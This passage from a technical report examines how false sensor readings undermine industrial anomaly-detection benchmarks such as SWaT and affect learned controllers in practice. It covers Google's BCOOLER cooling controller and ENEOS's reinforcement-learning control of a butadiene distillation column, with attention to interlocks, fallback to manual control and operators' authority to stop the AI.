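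Even the plain F1 scores overstate how well the detectors would work in a plant. For each detector, Sarfraz and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data, which a plant could not do in advance. One attack also accounts for most of the attack time. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a single disruption of the filtration lasted ten hours, and the labelled attacks total only about 15 hours. A detector that caught this attack perfectly and missed all the others would therefore have a plain F1 of nearly 0.8, about the same as the neural networks. The last column limits this effect by averaging over attacks instead of seconds, and there even PCA reaches only 0.574.

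Better scoring rules exist. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version of point adjustment that gives credit only if the alarm comes soon after the attack starts, which suits a plant where a late alarm is useless. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a measure that subtracts the score a random detector would earn. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several replacement rules on six other benchmarks and found that none gave random guessing an inflated score in a single honest run. Some of the rules failed when researchers could make several attempts and report only the best, so researchers should also report how many attempts they made.

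### What the labels call normal

A score also depends on which seconds the dataset labels as attacks. Goh and colleagues labelled each attack from its start to its end. In one attack, they held the raw water level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes, and the plant took nearly two hours to settle. A detector that kept flagging the disturbed plant would be right in practice, but most of its alarms would count as false.

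The normal data have problems too. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the official dataset page, says that the normal recording originally began with 30 minutes of staff draining a tank. A later version removes those minutes. A supposedly clean run from 2023 also covers WADI, where staff had set one flow to zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor. A model trained on that run would treat the zero flow as normal. Researchers also don't always use the same labels or signals. Sarfraz and colleagues list two versions of the WADI test data, each with 17,280 time points. One has 127 signals and 1,633 points labelled abnormal, and the other has 112 signals and 918 such points. PCA scores 0.501 on the first and 0.655 on the second.

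Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, argue that a single "attack" label hides very different behaviour. They measured drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching in three public datasets. In SWaT, signals typically jumped less during attacks than in normal operation, which the researchers interpret as frozen readings. But the figures are medians over all attack time, and the ten-hour disruption makes up about two thirds of that time, so they may mostly describe that one event.

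Sarfraz and colleagues say researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark, though it remains one of the most widely used, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). SWaT is still good for showing how a false reading spreads through a plant, but small differences between scores on it mean very little.

### One fault and 430 false alarms

Faults are far rarer in a working plant than in a test file. A detector that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If 1% of the checks on a healthy plant raise an alarm, operators get about 14 false alarms a day, or about 430 in a 30-day month. If the month has one real fault and the detector catches it, only about one alarm in 430 is real. Operators in the formaldehyde simulation could not ignore minor alarms for 18 minutes, so it is unrealistic to expect anyone to investigate all 430 carefully. Three of the seven people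 in Fung and colleagues' survey complained of false alarms, which the paper describes as leading to "wild goose chases".

The same detector can look excellent on a benchmark. Suppose it flags 90% of abnormal minutes and 1% of normal ones:

| Data | Share of time that is abnormal | Share of flagged minutes that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for one SWaT detector | 45% | 99% |
| SWaT's four attack days | 12% | 93% |
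| A plant with one hour-long fault a month | 0.14% | 11% |

The first row uses the mix of data in *Ti-iLSTM* (2026). All three rows use the same detector, and only the frequency of faults changes. A plant manager should therefore ask how many false alarms a detector raises in an ordinary month, which precision on a benchmark does not show.

Cutting false alarms to one a month would require lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.002%. Waiting for three alarms in a row may not be enough, because false alarms tend to cluster. An unusual but harmless operation, such as cleaning a filter, may last many minutes. If half of all false alarms continue into the next minute, the plant would still have about 54 runs of three or more each month, compared with about one every two years if each check were independent.

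The rate can also worsen after installation. Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* that sensor drift gradually changes what normal data look like, which limits a detector trained only once.

### Measuring the current before the network

SWaT's attackers changed readings on the network after the sensors had measured correctly. One proposed defence is to record each sensor's electrical signal before it enters that network. A separate device can measure the sensor's 4–20 milliamp current and send the value over an isolated connection to a computer, which compares it with the reading in the control system.

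For the 1 m tank, a current of 12 milliamps, halfway between 4 and 20, means 0.50 m. If the operator's screen shows 0.70 m, something has gone wrong between the sensor and the screen. Comparing the current with the displayed level would expose altered data, a wrong conversion setting or a server that keeps displaying an old value. The raw current also contains small, rapid variations that the control system may filter out. If they disappear, the sensor may be stuck. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) cites studies that use a sensor's characteristic noise to detect attacks and confirm that the signal comes from the right device.

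Checking the raw current cannot reveal that a sensor is measuring the wrong thing. If the tank's sensor reads 0.30 m too low and the true level is 0.80 m, the current is 12 milliamps and the screen shows 0.50 m, so the two agree. At Taum Sauk the pressure sensors correctly measured the water above them, but the sensors had moved, so a raw-signal monitor would have confirmed the false level. Raw data show only what the sensor sent, so Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024), which argues for this kind of monitoring, goes too far in calling them "ground truth".

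Control Global's main evidence comes from one large, unnamed factory. Machine learning on the factory's raw signals indicated that more than half the sensors were not working or were out of calibration, and that the feed pumps had problems. The ordinary control system had shown none of this. A financial analysis estimated the effect of the bad readings at 3% of net productivity. The article does not report how many sensors there were, how anyone confirmed the faults or how many of the warnings were false. In nuclear plants, fewer than 5% of the instrument channels that staff calibrated needed correction. An ordinary factory probably maintains its sensors less carefully, but one anonymous case is not enough evidence of a tenfold difference.

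The case for an independent record is stronger than the case for this result. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, 40 monitoring stations around Chernobyl reported radiation 3 to 600 times higher than usual. An analysis described in Control Global used physical limits and data from a second network to conclude that radioactivity had not caused the increase. A separate record of the detectors' own signals might have shown whether the false values arose in the instruments or later.

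### Alarm, substitute or trip

A detector that raises 430 false alarms for every real fault should not be able to shut down a plant. Even if every shutdown for a real fault prevented an accident, the accident would have to cost more than 430 unnecessary shutdowns to justify giving the detector that power. A fixed interlock is better suited to shutting down the plant. In the simulated chemical plant that Hu and colleagues use, an interlock stops the process when the reactor pressure reading exceeds 3,000 kPa. Engineers can test such a rule completely. It fails if the pressure sensor reads too low, but an independent second sensor guards against that more reliably than a learned model would. The detector should also not be able to cancel the interlock's shutdown by flagging a sensor as faulty, because one mistake would then remove the protection.

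Substituting the model's estimate for the suspect reading keeps the plant running, but it requires knowing which sensor is wrong. If two flow meters read 10 and 14 and the model estimates 12, the estimate is wrong whichever meter is right. In Fung and colleagues' tests, the largest residual was usually on the wrong signal, so automatic substitution would often replace a healthy reading with an estimate based partly on a false one. Substitution is easier to defend where a separate instrument measures the same quantity, and even then only for a limited time. For example, software can estimate a tank's level from its inflow and outflow, but if the flow meters' error adds up to 1 mm of water a minute, the estimate will be off by 6 cm after an hour.

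That makes an alarm the sensible default, as long as it is rare enough for people to investigate and shows the signals most likely to be false next to an independent reading. The type of fault should affect the urgency. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that a spike from a valve slamming might require an immediate trip, while a slow drift might require recalibration over several hours. Detectors are not yet good at distinguishing fault types. A simple model separated attacks from normal operation in SWaT with an F1 of 0.85, but scored only 0.38 when it also had to name the type of behaviour. That task is harder, though, and the labels came from a rule of thumb.

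A plant can also take a cautious step that is easy to reverse. If the detector flags a tank's level reading as possibly false, the control system could close the inlet and supply customers from stored water while someone reads the gauge. This would prevent an overflow without shutting down the whole plant, and a false alarm would do little harm as long as the stored water lasted. But stopping a chemical dose can be as harmful as adding too much, so engineers have to choose the safe action for each sensor in advance.

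## Cooling two commercial buildings by reinforcement learning

The detectors that researchers tested on SWaT's data only raised alarms, but a controller that learns from sensor data has to act on it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the best public account of such a controller in ordinary buildings. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls supplier Trane used it to run the cooling plants at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The paper gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong, including with the sensors.

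### From Google's data centres to other people's buildings

Google had started with its own data centres, where from 2016 a learned system recommended cooling settings and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported energy savings of around 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that this figure was later criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

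In 2017 Google began letting the system control the cooling directly, a change it announced in August 2018. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators had found the system's recommendations too much work to carry out by hand. The move to direct control was therefore made partly at the operators' request. Average savings rose from 12% to around 30% over nine months, although Google had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range.

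In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes whether it used reinforcement learning or predictive control. Luo and colleagues, though, describe its core algorithm as similar to their own. The distinction matters little for safety, since both kinds of controller rely on sensors to predict the effects of their actions. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Google system that learned to regulate a server floor after a few hours of exploration.

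### A hundred thousand options every five minutes

A chiller cools water, which pumps send around the building to collect heat. Cooling towers outside then release that heat into the air. Fixed rules, known as the sequence of operations, normally determine which machines run and at what setpoints. The learned controller, BCOOLER, selects the machines and setpoints instead, while the machines' own ordinary controllers still keep them at those setpoints.

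Every five minutes, BCOOLER takes in 50 values, which engineers selected from 176 available, and chooses 12 settings. These include the water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow through the pumps, and how many pumps and towers to run. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there would be about 10 million combinations. The software reduces these to about 100,000 by discarding combinations that break fixed limits and concentrating on settings close to the current ones.

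For each combination of settings it considers, BCOOLER uses neural networks to predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 readings with limits will reach. It rejects any combination predicted to break a limit, then usually picks the one with the lowest predicted power use from the rest. The networks retrain every day on the data collected so far.

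Hand-written rules still decided how many chillers to run. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a 15-minute forecast is too short for this decision.

### Caution from disagreement

BCOOLER uses ten networks with the same design. Each starts from different random values and receives the training data in a different order. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and to disagree about rare ones, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of how little they know. Engineers call such a group an ensemble. If μ is the average prediction for a limited reading and σ is the standard deviation across the networks, an action passes only if

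μ + ασ ≤ u

where u is the limit and α, which sets the degree of caution, was 1. For a lower limit, the margin goes the other way. BCOOLER also adds the standard deviation to the predicted energy use before comparing the remaining actions.

Suppose the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). With invented numbers for three actions, the choice looks like this:

| Action | Predicted peak temperature | With margin | Predicted power | With margin | Result |
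|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8 ± 0.5°F | 45.3°F | 380 ± 10 kW | 390 kW | Rejected |
| B | 44.5 ± 0.2°F | 44.7°F | 400 ± 10 kW | 410 kW | Chosen |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.3°F | 44.3°F | 395 ± 30 kW | 425 kW | Allowed but not chosen |

Option A has the lowest average predicted cost, but the networks' predictions of its temperature differ too much. Option C looks slightly cheaper than B until a penalty is added for differences between the networks' predictions. The penalty is useful because a search through 100,000 options tends to find the ones whose cost the networks have underestimated.

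BCOOLER explores in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times on a full day. When exploring, it chooses at random among the allowed actions but favors those with more disagreement in their energy predictions, so action C becomes more likely than action B. This produces data about unfamiliar settings. Exploring may raise the electricity bill, but the temperature margin stays in place.

Disagreement among the ensemble's ten networks can indicate an unfamiliar sensor reading. But all ten receive the same readings, so if a false reading looks ordinary, they may agree closely on a wrong answer. The three alarms at Buncefield had the same problem, since they all relied on one gauge.

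### Limits on commands and limits on the future

The facility managers and engineers eventually wrote down 59 limits on BCOOLER's actions and 24 on future readings. A typical action limit might be that a chiller's setpoint must not exceed 42°F. BCOOLER can guarantee that it obeys such a limit because it only has to check its own command before sending it, which requires no forecast.

A limit on a future reading might require the water to stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. The water temperature depends on the weather, how many people are in the building and how the machines respond. BCOOLER stays within such a limit only if its prediction is right, and the managers accepted occasional small violations.

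Predictions can be wrong even with perfect sensors. The fixed rules had kept many settings almost constant, so the early networks could predict energy use well without using the settings, which made them useless for choosing between settings. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They fixed it by selecting the inputs more carefully and training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the fixed rules had produced about ten times as much data.

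False readings affect the predicted limits in at least three ways. In one, a wrong input, such as the reading from a stuck outdoor thermometer, can produce a bad forecast. The water temperature may then break its limit, though this reveals that something is wrong.

An error is worse if it is in the sensor the limit applies to. Suppose the sensor on the outgoing water reads 2°F low. The networks learned from that sensor, so they may correctly predict a reading of 44.7°F. The true temperature is then 46.7°F, but the forecast looks accurate and BCOOLER is recorded as having kept the limit.

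A false reading can also change the limit. One of the temperature limits depended on six other values, some measured and some set by managers. An error in one of those measurements could allow water temperatures that the managers meant to forbid.

The guarantee on commands still holds, but it covers only the values BCOOLER sends. A chiller with a miscalibrated thermometer will deliver water at the wrong temperature even when the command is correct.

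### Thermometers that drifted

The chillers' outlets feed a common pipe with its own temperature sensor. When only one chiller is running, its outlet sensor and the pipe's sensor should read almost the same, though even perfect sensors would differ slightly because they are in slightly different places. Luo and colleagues plotted one reading against the other and found that the difference was often larger than that. The relationship between the readings also changed abruptly when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors.

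The comparison is a simple residual check. It costs nothing because the plant already has both sensors, but it can't show which one is wrong.

Recalibrating a sensor improves its readings but creates a problem for a controller that learns, because the old training data no longer match the new readings. If BCOOLER had a month of data when the technician recalibrated a sensor, the first day of corrected readings would make up only about 3% of the next training set.

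Before training, the team also found missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors, and sensors that used different units from the limits. They recalculated some values, inferred others from related measurements, and dropped what they couldn't repair. They then used the list of problems from the first site as a checklist for the second.

BCOOLER continued to receive bad data after it took control. Automatic checks caught many of the problems, and BCOOLER filled short gaps with earlier readings. This is reasonable for water temperature over five minutes, but over a longer gap the filled-in values would look like readings from a stuck sensor. The team discovered other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely, or after the building system had removed it from control.

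### When a learned correction becomes a hazard

BCOOLER also learned to work around some of the miscalibration. In the paper's example, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, and the water temperature at the main sensor was not allowed to exceed 45°F. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that measured 43°F at the main sensor, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor then read 45°F.

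Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and if the main sensor was right, it was. The readings alone cannot establish that:

| Situation | Chiller setpoint | Main sensor | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high, no correction | 45°F | 43°F | 43°F |
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high, learned correction | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F |
| Main sensor reads 2°F low, learned correction | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |
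| Technician repairs the chiller sensor, correction remains | 47°F | 47°F | 47°F |

The second and third rows have the same setpoint and readings, but in the third the water is 2°F too warm. BCOOLER cannot distinguish the two cases from these sensors. It learns to meet the setpoint as measured by the main sensor, whether or not that sensor is accurate, so if the sensor kept drifting downward, BCOOLER would keep letting the water get warmer.

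The danger in the last row differs from the others because a repair causes it. The correction was right until the technician fixed the fault, and how long it would persist afterward depends on what the networks had learned. A network that used the current difference between the two sensors might adjust at once, while one that had learned a fixed 2°F offset would need new data. The paper doesn't report which of these BCOOLER's networks did.

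A learned correction can also hide the need for maintenance. Staff who see the main sensor reading exactly 45°F have little reason to inspect anything, and the only sign of a problem is the odd-looking setpoint of 47°F.

In an office building, a 2°F error in the chilled water temperature mostly affects comfort and humidity. In a reactor or a fuel tank, an error that size could be much more serious, so the correction should have a fixed maximum, and an independent sensor should confirm it. A persistent 2°F difference ought to generate a repair request even in an office building. After the repair, the plant could run on its fixed rules until engineers have checked the networks against the new readings.

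### Handing the plant back

BCOOLER sent its settings to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment. Google's data centres used a similar two-stage check, first in the cloud and then on site.

The fixed rules controlled each plant by default. BCOOLER could take over only after an operator of the building system flipped a switch, and it lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. It also lost control if it produced no action, which sometimes happened because the limits contradicted one another. The developers and Trane could each stop it by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could return. In contrast, the original MCAS could start moving the stabiliser again five seconds after a pilot's correction.

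Gamble and Gao describe the same kind of exit for the data centres, with a smooth transfer so that the equipment's settings don't change suddenly.

The automatic exit works only when a reading shows the violation, so in the third row of the table, where the main sensor reads 45°F, nothing triggers the switch. A person who noticed the problem could still turn BCOOLER off, and that would help even with the bad sensor in place. If the fixed rules set the chiller to 45°F, the chiller's own accurate sensor would hold the water there. A fallback controller that has not learned the correction doesn't repeat the resulting error, but it will do no better than BCOOLER if both use the same false reading.

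### How good is the evidence for 9% and 13%?

BCOOLER and the fixed rules controlled each site on alternate days for about three months, so both operated under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each changeover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

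BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the fixed rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The trial design was good for measuring savings. Engineers had tuned the fixed rules beforehand, so an average plant might gain more. However, both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines are near full capacity and the controller has fewer options. Savings might therefore have been smaller over a full summer.

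BCOOLER stayed within the limits on future readings about as often as the fixed rules did. Both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight, and the team relaxed some of them. That was probably sensible, since the managers had never had to write such limits down before, but it means the trial partly determined the limits.

The paper reports no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. The trials were too short to run two versions side by side under a range of conditions, as each ablation would have required. So nobody knows how much the ensemble, the data cleaning or the learned sensor correction contributed to the savings or to staying within the limits.

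The paper also does not report a trial in which anyone deliberately falsified a sensor. It describes only faults that occurred by chance and that somebody noticed. Engineers could start testing with recorded data, adding 2°F to the readings of one sensor at a time and counting how many of BCOOLER's choices would have changed. The Tennessee researchers tested their nuclear sensor models in much the same way.

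In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) falsified sensor readings in a simulation of 20 building zones. A simple controller increased the ventilation whenever carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. With ordinary sensor drift, its decisions differed from those of a controller with perfect information 2.6% of the time. With eight times as much drift, they differed 7% of the time, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed.

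This result is mildly reassuring for ventilation but is little evidence about BCOOLER. Carbon dioxide exceeded the threshold 41% of the time even with perfect information and 48% of the time with no extra ventilation, so bad sensors could do little harm. The simulated drift was also random, while BCOOLER searches for the action that uses the least energy within its limits. This search often takes it right up to a limit, where even a small error in the wrong direction matters.

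### What has gone into service since

Rawat classes the two buildings as field experiments rather than a broad rollout, and most research in this area still doesn't reach that stage. An older count by Wang and Hong, cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), found that 11% of studies of reinforcement learning in buildings had tested it in a real building. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) also finds very few studies of real-world use in industrial energy systems.

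Data centres have adopted this kind of control faster. Meta has used AI to adjust the airflow in its data centres since 2021, with a controller that learns in a physics-based simulator. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot cut the energy used by supply fans by 20% and water use by 4%. The company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). A simulator helps with sensor safety because engineers can falsify any reading in it without overheating a server.

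Phaidra (2026), whose chief executive, Jim Gao, previously led DeepMind's energy team, is extending its learned controllers across the liquid-cooled data centres of the cloud company CoreWeave. The controllers adjust the cooling when the computers' power use rises, before the coolant has warmed up. In its announcement, Phaidra reports that this made temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller than with well-tuned conventional controllers, but it doesn't say what happens when a power reading is false.

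The controller in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) went further than BCOOLER in one respect, because it sets fan speeds and valve openings itself. It learned from past records and then ran for a total of 2,000 hours in a working data centre, saving 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking a limit. During training, high temperatures reduce the controller's score, which discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the controller will prevent them. The team also built a small test room with 22 servers, because violations are unacceptable in a commercial data centre. A room like that would be a good place to try deliberate sensor faults.

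*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed protection against bad readings, in a hotel cooling system. One of the system's models forecasts temperatures and learns from every new reading, so a false reading can also distort what it learns. Five separate checks handle missing values, restrict temperatures to a physical range, remove invalid numbers, limit how far one reading can change the model, and protect the saved model from corruption.

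Ali and colleagues argue that a bad reading does little lasting harm because the next accurate one corrects the model. This argument holds for a spike but not for drift, where the next reading is also wrong and still within the permitted range.

The hotel's valve controller also has fixed limits that learning cannot change. It can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a false reading would take at least 50 minutes to open a closed valve fully. That leaves time for someone to intervene if they have a reason to check. So far the controller has run only in "shadow" mode on 104 cooling units, meaning it records its recommendations but doesn't carry them out.

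## Four years of AI control at a butadiene distillation column

At ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a machine-learning controller has been setting two valves on a distillation column since 2022, with no ordinary controller in between. The plant gave it this direct control in stages.

### Two valves every fifteen minutes

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Steam supplies part of the heat. The rest is waste heat from other processes, which is cheaper but varies. Rain and sudden changes in air temperature also disturb the column. If the liquid level swings, the butadiene may not meet its specification. Using more steam than necessary wastes energy.

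Neither the plant's ordinary control loops nor its more advanced model-based control could manage this. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, the Japanese control-system maker that supplied the AI, sponsored the article. Sakura said the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well. That was a sensible way to choose where to use AI, and it meant the operators already knew how to run the column themselves.

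### How the learning method works

Yokogawa's method is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The company and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it in 2018 from a method for training robots, according to a Yokogawa consultant in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

Dynamic policy programming changes the control rule gradually. The rule, or policy π, gives every possible action a a probability in each situation s. After some trials, the method updates the probabilities in proportion to

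π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(η · A(s,a))

where A estimates how much better the action is than the alternatives, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a valve can close a little, stay put or open a little, each with a probability of one third, and the trials score these −1, 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the new probabilities are 19%, 31% and 51%. A method that simply chose the best score would jump to opening the valve every time, so one misleading trial could do more damage.

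The kernel part estimates the score of an unfamiliar situation from similar ones, much as kernel regression predicts sensor readings in nuclear plants. The factorial part handles each valve separately. If each valve has seven possible settings, ten valves have 282 million combinations but only 70 individual settings. With two valves the reduction is small, from 49 to 14.

The research papers describe tests of the approach on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) introduced the method, abbreviated FKDPP. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, extended the work to a whole plant. Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, tried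 to make the results depend less on well-chosen settings. Yokogawa also tried FKDPP on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019.

*Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that FKDPP needed only about 30 learning trials on a simulator for the butadiene column. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop the method, calls the design of the reward function (the formula that scores each result) the key to reinforcement learning. Yokogawa's accounts of the column don't give that formula, so outsiders can't tell how the controller weighs a steadier level against lower steam costs.

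### From simulator to valves

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022. Yokogawa (2022), in a joint announcement with JSR, which then owned the plant, describes the checks, and Control Global adds the long advisory stage:

| Stage | Who set the real valves | What the team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a simulator | Operators | Whether the AI could learn a stable rule |
| Review against past and live plant data | Operators | Whether its choices were stable, and what it would have done when problems occurred |
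| Six months of advice | Operators, who typed in the settings they accepted | Whether those settings worked on the real column |
| Direct control from 17 January 2022 | The AI | Whether it could run without help |

Engineers sent the AI back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. The companies also held a workshop for everyone involved and answered staff concerns, such as possible harm to product quality, one at a time, according to *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from Japan's economy ministry (METI).

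The six-month trial was a long one. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, operators would have seen about 17,500 of them, in varied weather. The companies' accounts leave out what would be the most useful result: how many recommendations the operators rejected, and why.

The review and advice stages could reveal a bad recommendation, but only the simulator and direct control could show a series of them building on one another. In a recording, the level responds to what the operators did at the time, so the review couldn't show where the AI's own choices would have led. During the advice stage, a rejected setting never reached the valve, so its effects couldn't be seen either.

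### Limits, interlocks and a way back

Sakura's principle was that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Once the AI had direct control, fixed rules limited its commands. The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active in the DCS, and the team had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation.

These protections work well against bad commands but less well against false readings. If the level transmitter read low, the AI, like an ordinary controller, would hold the liquid too high while the screen showed it on target. Once the column had settled, both valves might be in normal positions, so limits on commands wouldn't block anything. An interlock would help only if it had its own level sensor, and the published accounts don't say whether it does.

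No test with a deliberately false reading appears in any of the accounts, although the team had a simulator where it could have run one safely. The simulated vinyl acetate plant in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) has 36 ready-made malfunctions, such as pump failures and heavy rain. Adding a drifting level transmitter to a simulator like that should be easy.

Returning to normal DCS operation also has a weakness, because it requires a person to adjust these two valves every 15 minutes. That was an excellent fallback in 2022, when the operators had just spent years doing it. After four years of automatic control, some of them may be out of practice, and new staff may never have done it for a whole shift. Kansai Electric, a power company in METI's casebook, has a similar worry about its own plants, where handling accidents still depends on veterans' knowledge. It now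 adds notes to its manuals explaining the finer points of each job. Running the column by hand for a shift every month or so would preserve more of the skill than notes would, but it would use some extra steam.

### Calls to ask permission

In Yokogawa's interview with the plant's staff, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days of direct control to ask whether they could stop the AI. The staff member explains that the operators were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The staff also say they had "no worries at all" about letting AI control the plant, because they could simply stop it.

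The operators evidently had the means to stop the AI but, understandably, weren't sure they had the authority. The companies had defined success as at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control, in the period before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. An operator who stopped it on day 20 could have made a government-subsidised project fail, perhaps over a valve movement that turned out to be right.

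The interview doesn't include the staff member's answer, but the AI ran for the full 35 days, so nobody stopped it. The trial's main result therefore depended partly on those phone calls. If the answer was "wait and see", the 35-day run reflects the operators' patience as well as the controller's ability.

A few minutes on the phone probably did little harm on a column that people used to adjust four times an hour. The delay could matter a great deal in a faster process, or at night if nobody answers. A plant can avoid this delay by telling operators in writing that they may stop the AI without asking, and by not treating a stop as a failed trial. Each stop would then also help show what had worried the operators.

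The staff say the operators now feel comfortable with the AI, and one describes its reliability as 100%. Some of that confidence is deserved, but the operators' earlier nervousness was useful because a false reading would also make the AI move the valves strangely. Operators who have learned to accept strange movements are less likely to investigate, so they can come to rely on the AI too much even when it has earned their trust.

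### What 840 hours and four years show

The AI ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification. At the old rate, operators would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. The trial continued after the maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

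The 35 days alone are modest evidence of reliability. An AI that needed human intervention once every 280 hours on average would still have a 5% chance of running for 840 hours without it (e⁻³ = 0.05). By the same calculation, four trouble-free years would rule out a rate much above once in 16 months, which is a good record for a job that used to need constant attention.

The four years of operation are much weaker evidence of how the AI handles sensor faults, because the serious faults, which matter most, may never have occurred. A level sensor that fails silently once in fifty years on average has about a 92% chance of lasting four years without such a failure.

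The companies report that the AI used about 40% less steam than manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. If that steam were half of the column's total, the saving would be 20% of the total. The announcement doesn't describe a trial like the one for BCOOLER, in which the old and new controllers ran on alternate days. Without such a trial, changes in the supply of waste heat or in the feed could explain part of the difference. A large saving is still plausible, since the purpose of the project was to use more waste heat.

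Yokogawa's accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the model changed after a shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cites the model's continued use after the plant was modified during a shutdown as evidence of robustness. The staff interview says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day trial. The two may refer to different shutdowns, but if engineers had revised the model to suit the modified plant, its success there would be weaker evidence of robustness.

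All these results come from the vendor and its customer, mostly in press releases and sponsored articles. The four years of use are more convincing than the percentages, because ENEOS Materials has little reason to keep using a controller that makes poor-quality butadiene.

### What Japan's guidelines leave out

In *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing that Yokogawa had checked the model against government guidance. Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries had published its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) because plant owners had no accepted way to judge whether machine-learning software was reliable enough to use.

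The guidelines cover three kinds of quality, starting with the whole system. "Quality in use" is what the whole system must achieve, such as never pushing equipment past its safe limits. "External quality" is what the machine learning component must do to achieve this, such as keeping its commands within a set range. "Internal quality" concerns how developers build and maintain that component, including whether the training data cover enough conditions. The requirements are stricter when a wrong output could do more harm.

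The guidelines can relax those requirements when there are other protections. They distinguish an "external safety mechanism", which corrects or blocks the AI's output, from independent safety systems such as interlocks, which protect the plant whatever the AI does. The column has both. The guidelines rate learned software no higher than SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. They also treat an ensemble as a single component, so BCOOLER's ten networks would not count as ten layers of protection.

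The guidelines cover only the risk from errors in the machine-learning software's output, and exclude hardware reliability and the procedures that plant staff follow. A company could therefore complete the assessment without deciding what happens when a transmitter fails or whether an operator needs permission to stop the AI. According to the guidelines, following them is not enough to ensure the safety of a whole plant, so owners have to deal with both questions separately.

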